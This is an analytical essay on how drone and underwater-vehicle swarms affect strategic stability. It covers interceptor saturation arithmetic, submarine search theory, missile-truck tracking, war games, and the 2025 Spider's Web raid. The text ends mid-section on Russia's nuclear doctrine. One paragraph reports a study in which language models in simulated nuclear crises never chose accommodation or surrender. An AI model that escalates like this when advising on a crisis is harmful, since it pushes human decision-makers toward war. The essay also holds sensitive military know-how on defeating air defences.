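Simple models can help set a limit on the number of drones near a rival's forces by suggesting roughly how many drones or underwater vehicles would threaten each kind of weapon. Cheap drones can exhaust an air defence by numbers alone. Submarines in the open ocean are hard to find, even for swarms much larger than any in service, mainly because underwater sensors have a short range. The safety of missile trucks depends largely on whether drones can survive above them.

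### When the interceptors run out

Suppose 100 drones attack an area defended by 60 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires each interceptor at a different drone, they destroy 48 drones on average and 52 get through. The table shows the results for other numbers of attackers when the defender has time to fire again at drones it missed.

| Drones attacking | Drones that get through, on average |
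|---|---|
| 40 | Almost none |
| 50 | 2 or 3 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 100 | 52 |
| 200 | 152 |

Doubling the attack from 50 drones to 100 lets through about twenty times as many. The larger attack saturates the defence, meaning that once the defender has used every interceptor, each further drone gets through. Improving the interceptors helps less than adding more. Raising the success rate of 60 interceptors to 95% would still let 43 of the 100 drones through, while adding 40 interceptors of the original kind would reduce the number to 20.

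A defender can also run out of time. If it can fire only ten interceptors a minute and the drones cross its zone in three minutes, it fires 30 interceptors, the other 30 go unused, and 76 drones get through. An uncoordinated salvo can have the same effect, since a launch timetable is enough to make its drones arrive together.

Defenders also benefit from coordination. If the launchers chose targets at random without telling one another, the 60 interceptors would destroy about 38 drones instead of 48, because several would chase the same drone.

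### Fifty drones and fifty points

To isolate what coordination adds for the attacker, we can round the 52 survivors down to 50 and assume that people chose 50 points for them before the launch. If each surviving drone picks a point at random, some points get several drones and others get none. Each drone has a 49/50 chance of not picking a given point, so the chance that none of the 50 picks it is (49/50)^50, or about 36%. The drones therefore reach about 32 points on average. With perfect coordination, each drone takes a different point and they reach all 50.

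The difference of 18 points overstates the value of coordination autonomy, because a planner could have assigned drones to points before launch. With 100 drones, each point gets two. If the defence shoots down half the drones at random, each point has about a one in four chance of losing both, and the survivors reach about 38 points. Planning thus accounts for six of the 18 extra points, and the other 12 depend on the drones adjusting to losses in flight.

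Those 12 points also depend on the links between the drones. If jamming splits the survivors into two groups of 25, and each group coordinates perfectly but has no information about the other, together they reach about 38 points, no better than the advance plan.

An attacker can make up for poor coordination by sending more drones. If each drone picks one of the 50 points at random, about 114 must arrive to reach 45 of them, whereas a perfectly coordinated group needs 45. At $35,000 each, the price of an American LUCAS drone, the extra 69 would cost $2.4 million, less than one Patriot interceptor. Coordination is worth more when drones are expensive or scarce. Neither approach requires engagement autonomy, because people picked the points.

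These figures come from arithmetic, not from a trial. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models drones fighting drones. It converts the attacking swarm into an "effective" number of attackers, which accounts for both sides' weapons, and estimates that the defender needs about twice that many drones. If 50 attackers count as 50, the defender needs about 100. But when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the effective number rises by a factor of 10 to 100, so the same 50 attackers could require 1,000 defenders or more. The paper suggests that this critical range depends on the distance at which attackers begin to dodge, though it did not test this. A large stock of cheap interceptors may therefore be of little use if their weapons' range is too short.

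Such requirements also depend on the model. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three simplified models with a simulation that includes chance, in a battle of 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders. One of the three could produce defences that worked only through an unphysical effect, which the paper calls "ghost-herding", and it matched the simulation much less well than the others. The paper then sets 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders. The number of defenders needed to protect the target varied with the model and with modest changes in weapon effectiveness. A government that reads in a study that it needs 60 interceptors should therefore check how that number changes under a different model.

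### The price of shooting down a drone

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of stopping a weapon with the price of the weapon. Iran's Shahed drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each to make, and the American Coyote interceptor drone costs $126,500, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down*. The price of the guided rockets that fighter aircraft fire at drones comes from Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*, and the prices of the newest Patriot missile and of Ukrainian interceptor drones come from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing *National Defense Magazine*. The table compares these prices with that of a $35,000 drone, the middle of the Shahed's range.

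| Interceptor | Reported price | Multiple of a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | About $4.5 million | About 130 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $126,500 | 3.6 |
| Guided rocket from a fighter | $20,000–30,000, plus the cost of the flight | 0.6–0.9 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | $3,000–5,000 | About 0.1 |

The ratio is a poor guide to whether a single shot is worthwhile. A $4.5 million missile is good value if it saves a $500 million radar. The ratio matters more over a long campaign, when the defender has to replace the missiles it fires.

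American and Gulf batteries fired 943 Patriot missiles in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis cited by UNIAN. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025. At that rate, replacing that many missiles would take about 18 months. This estimate is rough because not all 943 were PAC-3s.

They were also not all aimed at drones, since Iran fired ballistic missiles too. Siegel, in *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies*, quotes an industry guide's warning that a Patriot destroying a $30,000 Shahed "is not really how the engagement is being fought". The guide's author works for a defence company, but the table gives some reason to believe him, since it shows that the US already has cheaper interceptors.

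An air defence can stop nearly every attack and still run out of interceptors. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United Arab Emirates claimed interception rates above 90%. The newspaper also reports an internal assessment that Qatar's Patriot stocks could last only four days at the rate they were being used. Qatar said its inventory remained well stocked.

A Patriot missile fired at a drone can no longer be used to stop a ballistic missile. Cheap drones therefore make the attacker's ballistic missiles more dangerous without coordinating or even hitting anything, and this may be the clearest way they change the balance between established weapons.

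### Cheaper interceptors

Ukraine's interceptor drones could reverse the cost ratio. A Ukrainian air defence officer says they now make 70% of all interceptions, according to UNIAN. In Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, Wild Hornets says it can produce its Sting interceptor for as little as $1,400 and that the drone's success rate has risen from about 70% to 90%. Siegel gives a price of $2,100 to $2,500.

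Siegel reports that Russia launched 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026, with a peak of 942 in one day. Even with the less favourable figures, where interceptors cost $2,500 each and succeed 70% of the time, stopping all 942 would take about 1,350 interceptors and cost $3.4 million, less than the price of one PAC-3 MSE missile.

Money would then no longer be the main constraint. The interceptors have a short range, so enough of them would have to be near each drone's route. People also have to steer them, and Wild Hornets attributes part of the improvement to pilots and radar teams gaining experience, which takes time. A defender with 1,350 interceptors and far fewer pilots faces the fan-out problem, and also has to stop two interceptors from chasing one drone while another gets past. Coordination autonomy may therefore help defenders at least as much as attackers.

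Other countries want the same savings. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports American interest in the Ukrainian designs, and *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a race in the United States and India to build interceptors for about $5,000. Defences against ballistic missiles are harder to make cheaply, but *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that alternatives to the Patriot are emerging and that officials hope to have some on the battlefield by the end of 2026. These would matter more for strategic stability than another cheap drone interceptor, because they could stop the ballistic missiles that defenders now have to save their Patriots for.

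The attacker can also adapt. UNIAN reports that a Ukrainian air force officer told an event that some Russian Shaheds now fly two and a half times faster than the ordinary version. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons are far cheaper to use than interceptors, but The Spokesman-Review reports that they have a mixed record or badly disrupt civilian life.

All these results depend mainly on how many effective shots the defender is assumed to be able to fire before the drones arrive. Both sides are limited by numbers, the attacker by drones and the defender by shots. Coordination makes the drones that get through more useful, but in the example above it adds 12 points out of 50, while doubling the size of the attack multiplies the number getting through by about twenty.

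### Searching a million square kilometres

A swarm hunting submarines faces a different problem, because it has to find its target. The theory of search began in a US Navy group that looked for efficient ways to find hostile submarines in the Second World War, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. Its basic formula for a random search gives the chance of detecting the target at least once:

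P = 1 − exp(−NWvt/A)

- N is the number of vehicles searching.
- W is the sweep width, the width in kilometres of the strip in which a passing vehicle detects the target.
- v is the speed of each vehicle, in kilometres an hour.
- t is the time spent searching, in hours.
- A is the area in which the target may be, in square kilometres.
- exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

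Suppose 100 UUVs with a sweep width of 4 kilometres travel at 10 kilometres an hour for 24 hours, looking for one submarine in a million square kilometres of ocean. Together they sweep 96,000 square kilometres, or 9.6% of the area. Their chance of detecting the submarine is 1 − exp(−0.096), about 9%. If the sweep width is only 1 kilometre, the chance falls to about 2%.

The chance is slightly below 9.6% because some vehicles search water that others have already covered. This overlap grows as the search goes on. After the vehicles have swept a total of a million square kilometres, a random search has only a 63% chance of success, and it must sweep three million to reach 95%. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

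| Search | Chance of detection in one day |
|---|---|
| 100 vehicles, 4-kilometre sweep width, 1 million square kilometres | 9% |
| Sweep width of 1 kilometre | 2% |
| 1,000 vehicles | 62% |
| Area of 50,000 square kilometres | 85% |
| Area of 30 million square kilometres | 0.3% |
| No overlap between vehicles, submarine stationary | 9.6% |

The last row shows that coordination adds little in a day, but it adds more in a longer search. After ten days, vehicles that never searched the same water twice would have a 96% chance of finding a stationary submarine, compared with 62% for vehicles searching at random. However, a real submarine can move into water that has already been searched, and slow underwater links make it hard for the vehicles to keep an up-to-date map of where they have been.

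The size of the search area matters most, so information that narrows it can help more than a swarm. During the Cold War, fixed listening arrays on the seabed gave the US Navy approximate positions from which to start looking for Soviet missile submarines, according to INFORMS (2017), a professional society for operations research. Submarines are easiest to find near their ports and in narrow straits because there is less area to search.

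### Short-range sensors and small fuel tanks

A sonar's sweep width depends on the water and on how quiet the target submarine is. Temperature and saltiness affect how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) uses simulations to estimate how a warming ocean will alter detection ranges in the North Atlantic and other waters. Submarines have also become quieter, which reduces the sweep width. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines have so much trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in 2009.

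More sensitive software could widen the strip again, but it would also report more noise as submarines. If 100 vehicles each make 1,000 checks an hour and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the swarm reports 24 false submarines a day. With a 9% chance each day of finding the real one, it would report about 250 false alarms for every true detection. Stefanick points out that false alarms barely slow a search if the vehicles can check them quickly. They harm tracking much more, because software can join several into the path of a submarine that does not exist.

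Even a correctly detected submarine may not be a missile submarine. Passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research body.

Endurance is the next obstacle. With a 4-kilometre sweep width, the 100 vehicles would need about 31 days for a 95% chance of finding the submarine, and each would travel about 7,500 kilometres. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a UUV with an advanced hydrogen power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at nearly the search speed. With that range, each vehicle would have to refuel at least twice during the search, not counting the journey out and back. With a 1-kilometre sweep width, the search would take four months.

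This obstacle may be shrinking for the largest vehicles. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, lists a range of 12,000 kilometres for the American Orca and 18,500 kilometres for a Chinese design about 40 metres long. Horowitz cautions that public information about the Chinese vehicles is limited. A fleet of a hundred robotic submarines that large would have little of the cost advantage that makes swarms attractive. Stefanick adds that the diesel engines that make the long ranges possible are noisy enough for others to hear.

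### Finding one boat and disarming a fleet

Suppose five missile submarines are at sea and searchers have a 9% chance of detecting each one on a given day, independently of the others. The chance of detecting all five that day is then about six in a million. An attacker that sinks one still faces retaliation from the other four.

Stefanick models a much stronger search, in which ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in three million square kilometres, roughly the size of the waters that China's or Russia's boats use close to home. He assumes that each searcher detects everything within ten kilometres, has no false alarms, and starts with accurate information about each target's patrol area, and that nobody hunts the searchers. They would still need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular missile submarine. Their chance of having found all five would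 be about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

Even 77% overstates the danger, because the searchers would find the boats at different times. A day after being found, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of 180,000 square kilometres. To destroy the whole fleet at once, the attacker has to follow each boat after finding it.

A UUV with little fuel cannot follow a submarine for months, so a swarm would have to pass the task from one vehicle to another. Stefanick estimates that this would take about 100,000 vehicles, spaced 10 kilometres apart over 10 million square kilometres. The spacing depends on how far a vehicle can signal to its replacement. If vehicles could signal over 20 kilometres, 25,000 would be enough. But louder signals are easier for the submarine to detect, and Stefanick doubts that even signals with a range of 10 kilometres would go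 unnoticed.

A country protecting its submarines can also use the random-search model. If its sensors detect intruders at three times the rate at which the intruders detect its submarines, it has a three-in-four chance of finding a given intruder before that intruder finds a submarine. Stefanick expects UUVs to be more useful for this kind of protection than for attack, because UUVs on defence would work close to their own ports, chargers and communication cables.

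The argument from fleet size is weakest for small nuclear powers. Britain has four missile submarines and usually only one on patrol. An attacker that found and trailed that boat could remove most of Britain's ability to retaliate, if the other three were in port and within reach.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

Some analysts think that better sensors and large numbers of drones will make submarines easy to find. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Sensors aboard many swarming unmanned vehicles* (2021) summarises a report for British parliamentarians in which the journalist David Hambling argued that drones are depriving submarines of their stealth. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study of the period to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based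 Deterrent*, urges American policymakers to prepare for the same danger. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar.

China's plans partly support these warnings. Horowitz describes a "Transparent Ocean" programme that would link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine their data. Erickson (2026), in a statement to the same commission, says China is rapidly increasing its stock of underwater gliders and large UUVs. Horowitz calls Transparent Ocean a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time, but says much of it is still research and prototypes. He thinks the ocean is unlikely to become fully transparent because moving data under water is so difficult.

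The latest detailed estimate, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), is also sceptical. Sanchez concludes that, of the technologies in the dispute, only AI that processes passive sonar signals can improve detection. He expects gradual progress and considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. In the earlier example, widening the sweep from 4 kilometres to 6 would raise the daily chance of detection from 9% to 13%, which would help a searcher but not enough to disarm an opponent. Stefanick likewise expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

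The disagreement is partly about dates and places. A study of the 2050s can be right without contradicting Stefanick's 20-year estimate. The City St George's article places its underwater swarms close to shore, where Stefanick also expects sensors to work well, though mostly for the coastal country. China could make the Taiwan Strait dangerous for American attack submarines without being able to find American missile submarines in the open Pacific.

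The prediction for the 2030s is hard to reconcile with Stefanick or Sanchez. The sceptics have the better case, because they follow the search from detection through to tracking, and large numbers of vehicles help least in moving from one to the other. A sensor with a much longer range would overturn their conclusions. In a given area, the result depends mainly on sweep width, so sensors are the main bottleneck, followed by endurance. Better coordination could not make up for a detection range of one kilometre per vehicle.

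### Following missile trucks

Drones can see much further over land than under water and can send pictures quickly, so missile trucks should be easier to find than submarines. The difficulty is keeping track of them. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 7,900 square kilometres after an hour. Roads and rivers shrink both areas, but an attacker that looks every ten minutes still has much less ground to search than one that looks every hour.

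*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, modelled constant surveillance of truck-mounted missile launchers by radar satellites. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The other side could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so MacDonald thought such surveillance was unlikely to undermine the survival of mobile missiles.

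Drones have since done better over Iran. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, as reported by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, says Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to destroy missile trucks from the air on a large scale. He credits prewar intelligence on the trucks' hiding places and routes, and what he presumes was a large number of drones flying "with near impunity". The 2026 campaign seems to have repeated this success. US Central Command said Iranian ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90%, according to the defence analyst Reuben F. Johnson.

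Launches can fall by 90% without 90% of the launcher trucks being lost, because some crews may be hiding or saving missiles. Reuben Johnson cites an estimate that about 150 launchers remained, and National Security Journal argues that many survive by moving or sheltering underground.

The result would also mean something different against a nuclear power. Destroying nine-tenths of a conventional missile force is a great success, but destroying nine-tenths of a force of 50 trucks with nuclear missiles would leave five. If an attacker has an accurate position for each truck 95% of the time, and the gaps occur independently, it has an 8% chance of having all 50 positions at any given moment. On average, it would lack the positions of two or three trucks.

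Hoffmann's drones flew at medium and high altitude, and he does not attribute the result to coordination between them. Iran could barely contest the airspace by then. Over a country with working air defences, an attacker that lost 5% of its drones every hour would have 29% left after a day. It would need replacements, so the number of drones would matter again.

A swarm would help when drones are lost, because the survivors can close the gaps, as in the valley search. If defenders shot down 30 of 100 drones, the rest could still check each patch of ground about every 14 minutes, compared with every ten before. Coordination autonomy is therefore more valuable here than in the ocean, though it cannot sustain a swarm that loses drones faster than its owner can replace them.

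### Decoys and tunnels

The owner of the trucks can add decoys. If there are 50 real trucks and 200 decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them apart, an attack with 100 accurate weapons destroys 20 real trucks on average. If drones could fly close enough to recognise 90% of the decoys without rejecting any real trucks, only 70 targets would remain, and 100 weapons would be enough to attack them all. Cheap drones might help more with recognising decoys than with searching for trucks, since they can look at a suspicious truck from several sides. But this depends on how good their sensors and software are, and on whether they survive long enough to take a close look.

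Trucks hidden in tunnels can survive even if an attacker's sensors detect every truck in the open. If each of the 50 trucks spends 23 hours a day in a tunnel, about two are in the open at any moment. An attacker that waits for the trucks to appear cannot destroy them all at once, though it can attack tunnel entrances or hit each truck as it comes out. Reuben Johnson calls the journey from the tunnel to the firing site a lethal bottleneck for Iranian crews. Such attacks may be enough to suppress launches in a long conventional war. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has much less room for error, because a missile from a single truck that reaches its firing site could destroy a city.

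Models of swarms hunting missile trucks depend most on the assumption that drones can keep watching despite attempts to shoot them down, blind them or fool them. Wermeling (2026) argues similarly in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that the survival of American launchers facing China may depend on disrupting Chinese surveillance. The main limits on a swarm are therefore its endurance and numbers where air defences still work, and its sensors where the trucks have good decoys. Even with unlimited drones, a swarm would still have to wait for trucks in tunnels to come out.

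## War games, survey experiments and real attacks on nuclear-armed states

A model can estimate how many missile trucks a swarm would find, but it cannot predict how the state that owns them would respond, and the strategic arguments depend on that response. These arguments are that leaders will tolerate losing machines, that fast software can turn a small clash into a large one, and that a state about to lose its nuclear weapons may use them first. War games have tested the first two. The third has been only partly tested, in real attacks such as Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers in June 2025.

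### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In a war game, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. In most games, every player gets the same scenario, so it is hard to tell which detail led to their decisions. Lin-Greenberg (2022) addressed this in *Wargame of Drones* by running two versions of one game.

Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was crewed and that the four people aboard had died. Players received one of the two versions at random, and the rest of the story was identical.

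All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert or a show of force. One planned to have fighters escort later drone flights and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there is a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that those three would be the ones that had lost a crew.

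Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions and relies more on what the players said. Players who had lost a drone joked, for example, that the US should send Katunia a bill. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Still, most of the drone teams worried that doing nothing would make the US look weak and invite an attack on a crewed aircraft.

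He then gave a similar story to 158 US military officers in a survey, with five possible responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

Two pairs of real incidents fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the US responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the drone. But when North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the US responded with a massive mobilisation.

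The results support the idea that two countries could destroy ten of each other's drones and stop there. They do not show that drone attacks are safe, because the drone in the game was an unarmed target. If a swarm bombed a barracks, the response would probably be more like the response to the lost crew. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses stop a country from carrying out its operations, and a swarm's owner might lose 50 drones in an afternoon.

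Restraint can also encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his games became more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. His later book argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. This gives leaders milder options, but it may also make it easier to start escalating. The seven games ended after one response, so they could not show which effect was stronger.

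### A war that moved from machines to people

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a war game over several rounds. It was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had autonomous weapons, and the players chose how much freedom to give them. RAND did not run a second version in which people controlled everything.

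The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published an account of the moves:

1. The US launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the US held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
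3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the US sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the US sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
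7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting reached people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding that people respond more strongly to deaths, but it also shows how attacks on machines can lead to attacks on people, which his shorter games could not show. Each side expected restraint over machines, and China may have regarded attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, but its opponents answered by attacking a submarine with a crew.

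RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The reported moves support her point about surprise more than the point about speed. An AI recommended a blockade that its opponents could not interpret, and this misunderstanding contributed to what followed. But Japan and the US sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which looks more like a considered human choice than a fight that finished before anyone could intervene.

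RAND concluded that escalation is much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire than when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. In the game, Japan and the US were closer to the safer arrangement, and China was closer to the more dangerous one. But China's arrangement gave it the initiative, and its opponents spent much of the game reacting.

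A government that learned from the game's winner might therefore give software more authority. That fits the argument that rivals will race to delegate, although one game cannot show whether China did well because of its machines or its players. The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. An opponent who doesn't know the setting, or who reads it as preparation for an attack, will miss the signal.

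### Threatening to let a computer decide

Automation could also signal resolve in a nuclear crisis. A government that threatens to start a nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy its own country. A computer programmed to launch would do so despite that risk. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this makes an automated threat more persuasive, though their experiments concern nuclear launch rather than swarms.

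In a survey experiment, people in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. People keep control of the launch in one version of the scenario, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if it detects the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

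| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Yes, the estimated chance of nuclear use rose by 12.3 percentage points | Yes, strong opposition to defying him rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Not clearly; the difference was in the expected direction but could have been chance |
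| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | No, the estimate was about 39% in both versions | Yes, support for defying him fell by about nine percentage points |

The results for the MPs are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. Automation might also have given them an excuse to give voters for backing down. The MPs may have compared the two threats directly, since they read both versions while each citizen read only one.

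In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fairly describes the first study but leaves out the differences between the three studies. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, which citizens in both public studies thought made an accidental launch more likely. They worry that a government might adopt it anyway for the bargaining advantage.

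They also suggest that the same logic might apply to conventional weapons. A government could announce, for example, that its swarm will attack any warship that crosses a line at sea, and that no officer can call it off. We can infer little from the experiment about whether this would work. Its participants had intelligence agencies to confirm that the automated system was on, and a foreign navy would probably have no such confirmation. The punishment would also be far smaller than a nuclear attack, so the navy might test the threat by sending one cheap drone boat across the line.

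### Games about drones in 2025 and 2026

Several recent war games have included large numbers of drones, but mostly to test whether the drones would help one side win. *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a game about long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before the war, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow, confined Taiwan Strait. *Aquatic Tiger* concludes that they would be useful but not decisive, and only if the US deployed them in large numbers as part of a wider operation. This fits the models in which sensors and geography matter more than coordination.

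UNITED24 Media's *War Games Show How 12,000 AI Drones Could Shatter Russia's Baltic Invasion*, which relays a report in *The Times*, describes a simulated Russian attack on Lithuania. In the version where Lithuania has no HX-2 attack drones, Russian troops seize about 30 kilometres of territory and declare it to be under Russia's nuclear protection, and NATO hesitates to respond. If Lithuania had the drones, the article says, Russia would lose over a third of its attacking troops in ten days. In tests, one pilot has reportedly controlled ten or more HX-2s in semi-autonomous swarms.

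If drones were destroying a Russian force on land that Moscow had just placed under its nuclear umbrella, Russia could withdraw, fight on or carry out its threat. The important question for strategic stability is which it would choose, and the reported casualty figure does not show this. The figure is also second-hand, and the Ukrainian outlet that published it has an interest in showing that drones can stop a Russian invasion.

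American games have also looked at defence against drones. *Countering the Swarm*, a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on a US-China war game and warns that American forces could suffer significant losses unless they improve their drone defences quickly. In March 2025 more than 100 people from over two dozen federal agencies took part in an exercise on protecting bases, according to RAND's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones?* (2025). It was the sixth in a series that began in 2022. Military Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases* (2025) reports that much of the series is classified, but one main finding was that the armed forces cannot protect bases inside the US by themselves. A base commander may need help from police or other agencies to deal with a truck parked outside the fence. These exercises help with planning, but they were not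 designed to test whether an attack would lead to a larger war.

In early 2023, CSIS researchers studied escalation more directly, using games that varied what experienced professionals knew about a rival's military AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on the strategies the players chose. The result is evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's technology is enough to make leaders reckless, although knowing that a rival has AI is less alarming than seeing its drones gather near a country's own submarines.

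The other study, a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, dealt with encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, its expert players concluded that the US and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. The CNAS report on the game (2024) presents such rules as a way to avoid incidents that could inflame a crisis. The players' advice supports the point about the river crossing, where one army can stop a spiral by capping the number of drones it sends. But the advice is about preventing a clash, so it doesn't show how two swarms behave when they meet.

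Some researchers now replace the human players with AI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that three language models never chose accommodation or surrender in simulated nuclear crises. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, and they acknowledge in their subtitle that nobody yet knows the answer. These results could matter if governments ask language models for advice in a crisis, but they are not evidence about how human leaders behave. A language model discussing strategy is also very different from the software that keeps drones from colliding.

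### Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked bombers that Russia uses to carry nuclear weapons and to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled small quadcopters into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near air bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres. The operation targeted five bases. Most of the confirmed damage was at Belaya in Siberia, over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Olenya in the Arctic.

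President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. The operators steered by video over Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that software also helped, and that some drones continued along a planned route to a preselected target after losing their signal. If this is accurate, the drones had some autonomy in navigation and the final approach, but people chose the targets. Neither Zelensky nor the SBU described the drones exchanging information or dividing targets among themselves.

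Estimates of the damage differ widely.

| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's SBU | 41 | Not separated from damaged aircraft in the headline claim |
| US officials, days after the attack | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Independent analysts using satellite images | No agreed total | About a dozen destroyed or badly damaged |
| Russian government | Several caught fire | None, according to a deputy foreign minister, who said Russia would repair them |

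The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it, and a satellite picture may show a burnt wing but miss a small hole in the fuselage. The SBU also had an obvious reason to overstate the damage, and the Russian government had one to understate it. The American and satellite estimates are safer to rely on. Losing even about ten bombers is serious, because most of them were Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s, which Russia no longer builds.

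The attack shows that bombers parked in the open are vulnerable to cheap drones launched from nearby. Drones from a few trucks reached closely parked aircraft worth many millions of dollars each, which supports the argument for dispersing forces. Military Times describes the videos of burning bombers as a chilling signal to other countries, including the United States.

We learn almost nothing about swarm autonomy from the raid, however. The fan-out was about one drone per operator, and the operators and their commanders could coordinate by talking. Ukraine achieved surprise through about a year and a half of planning and smuggling. A swarm might have needed fewer pilots. It might also have coped better if Russia had switched off the mobile networks around its bases, an obvious defence against a second such attack. The networks stayed on, so we cannot judge the size of that advantage from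 this raid.

### What Russia did next

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists several conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on critical state or military facilities that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to retaliate. Another is reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched in a massive attack and are crossing Russia's border.

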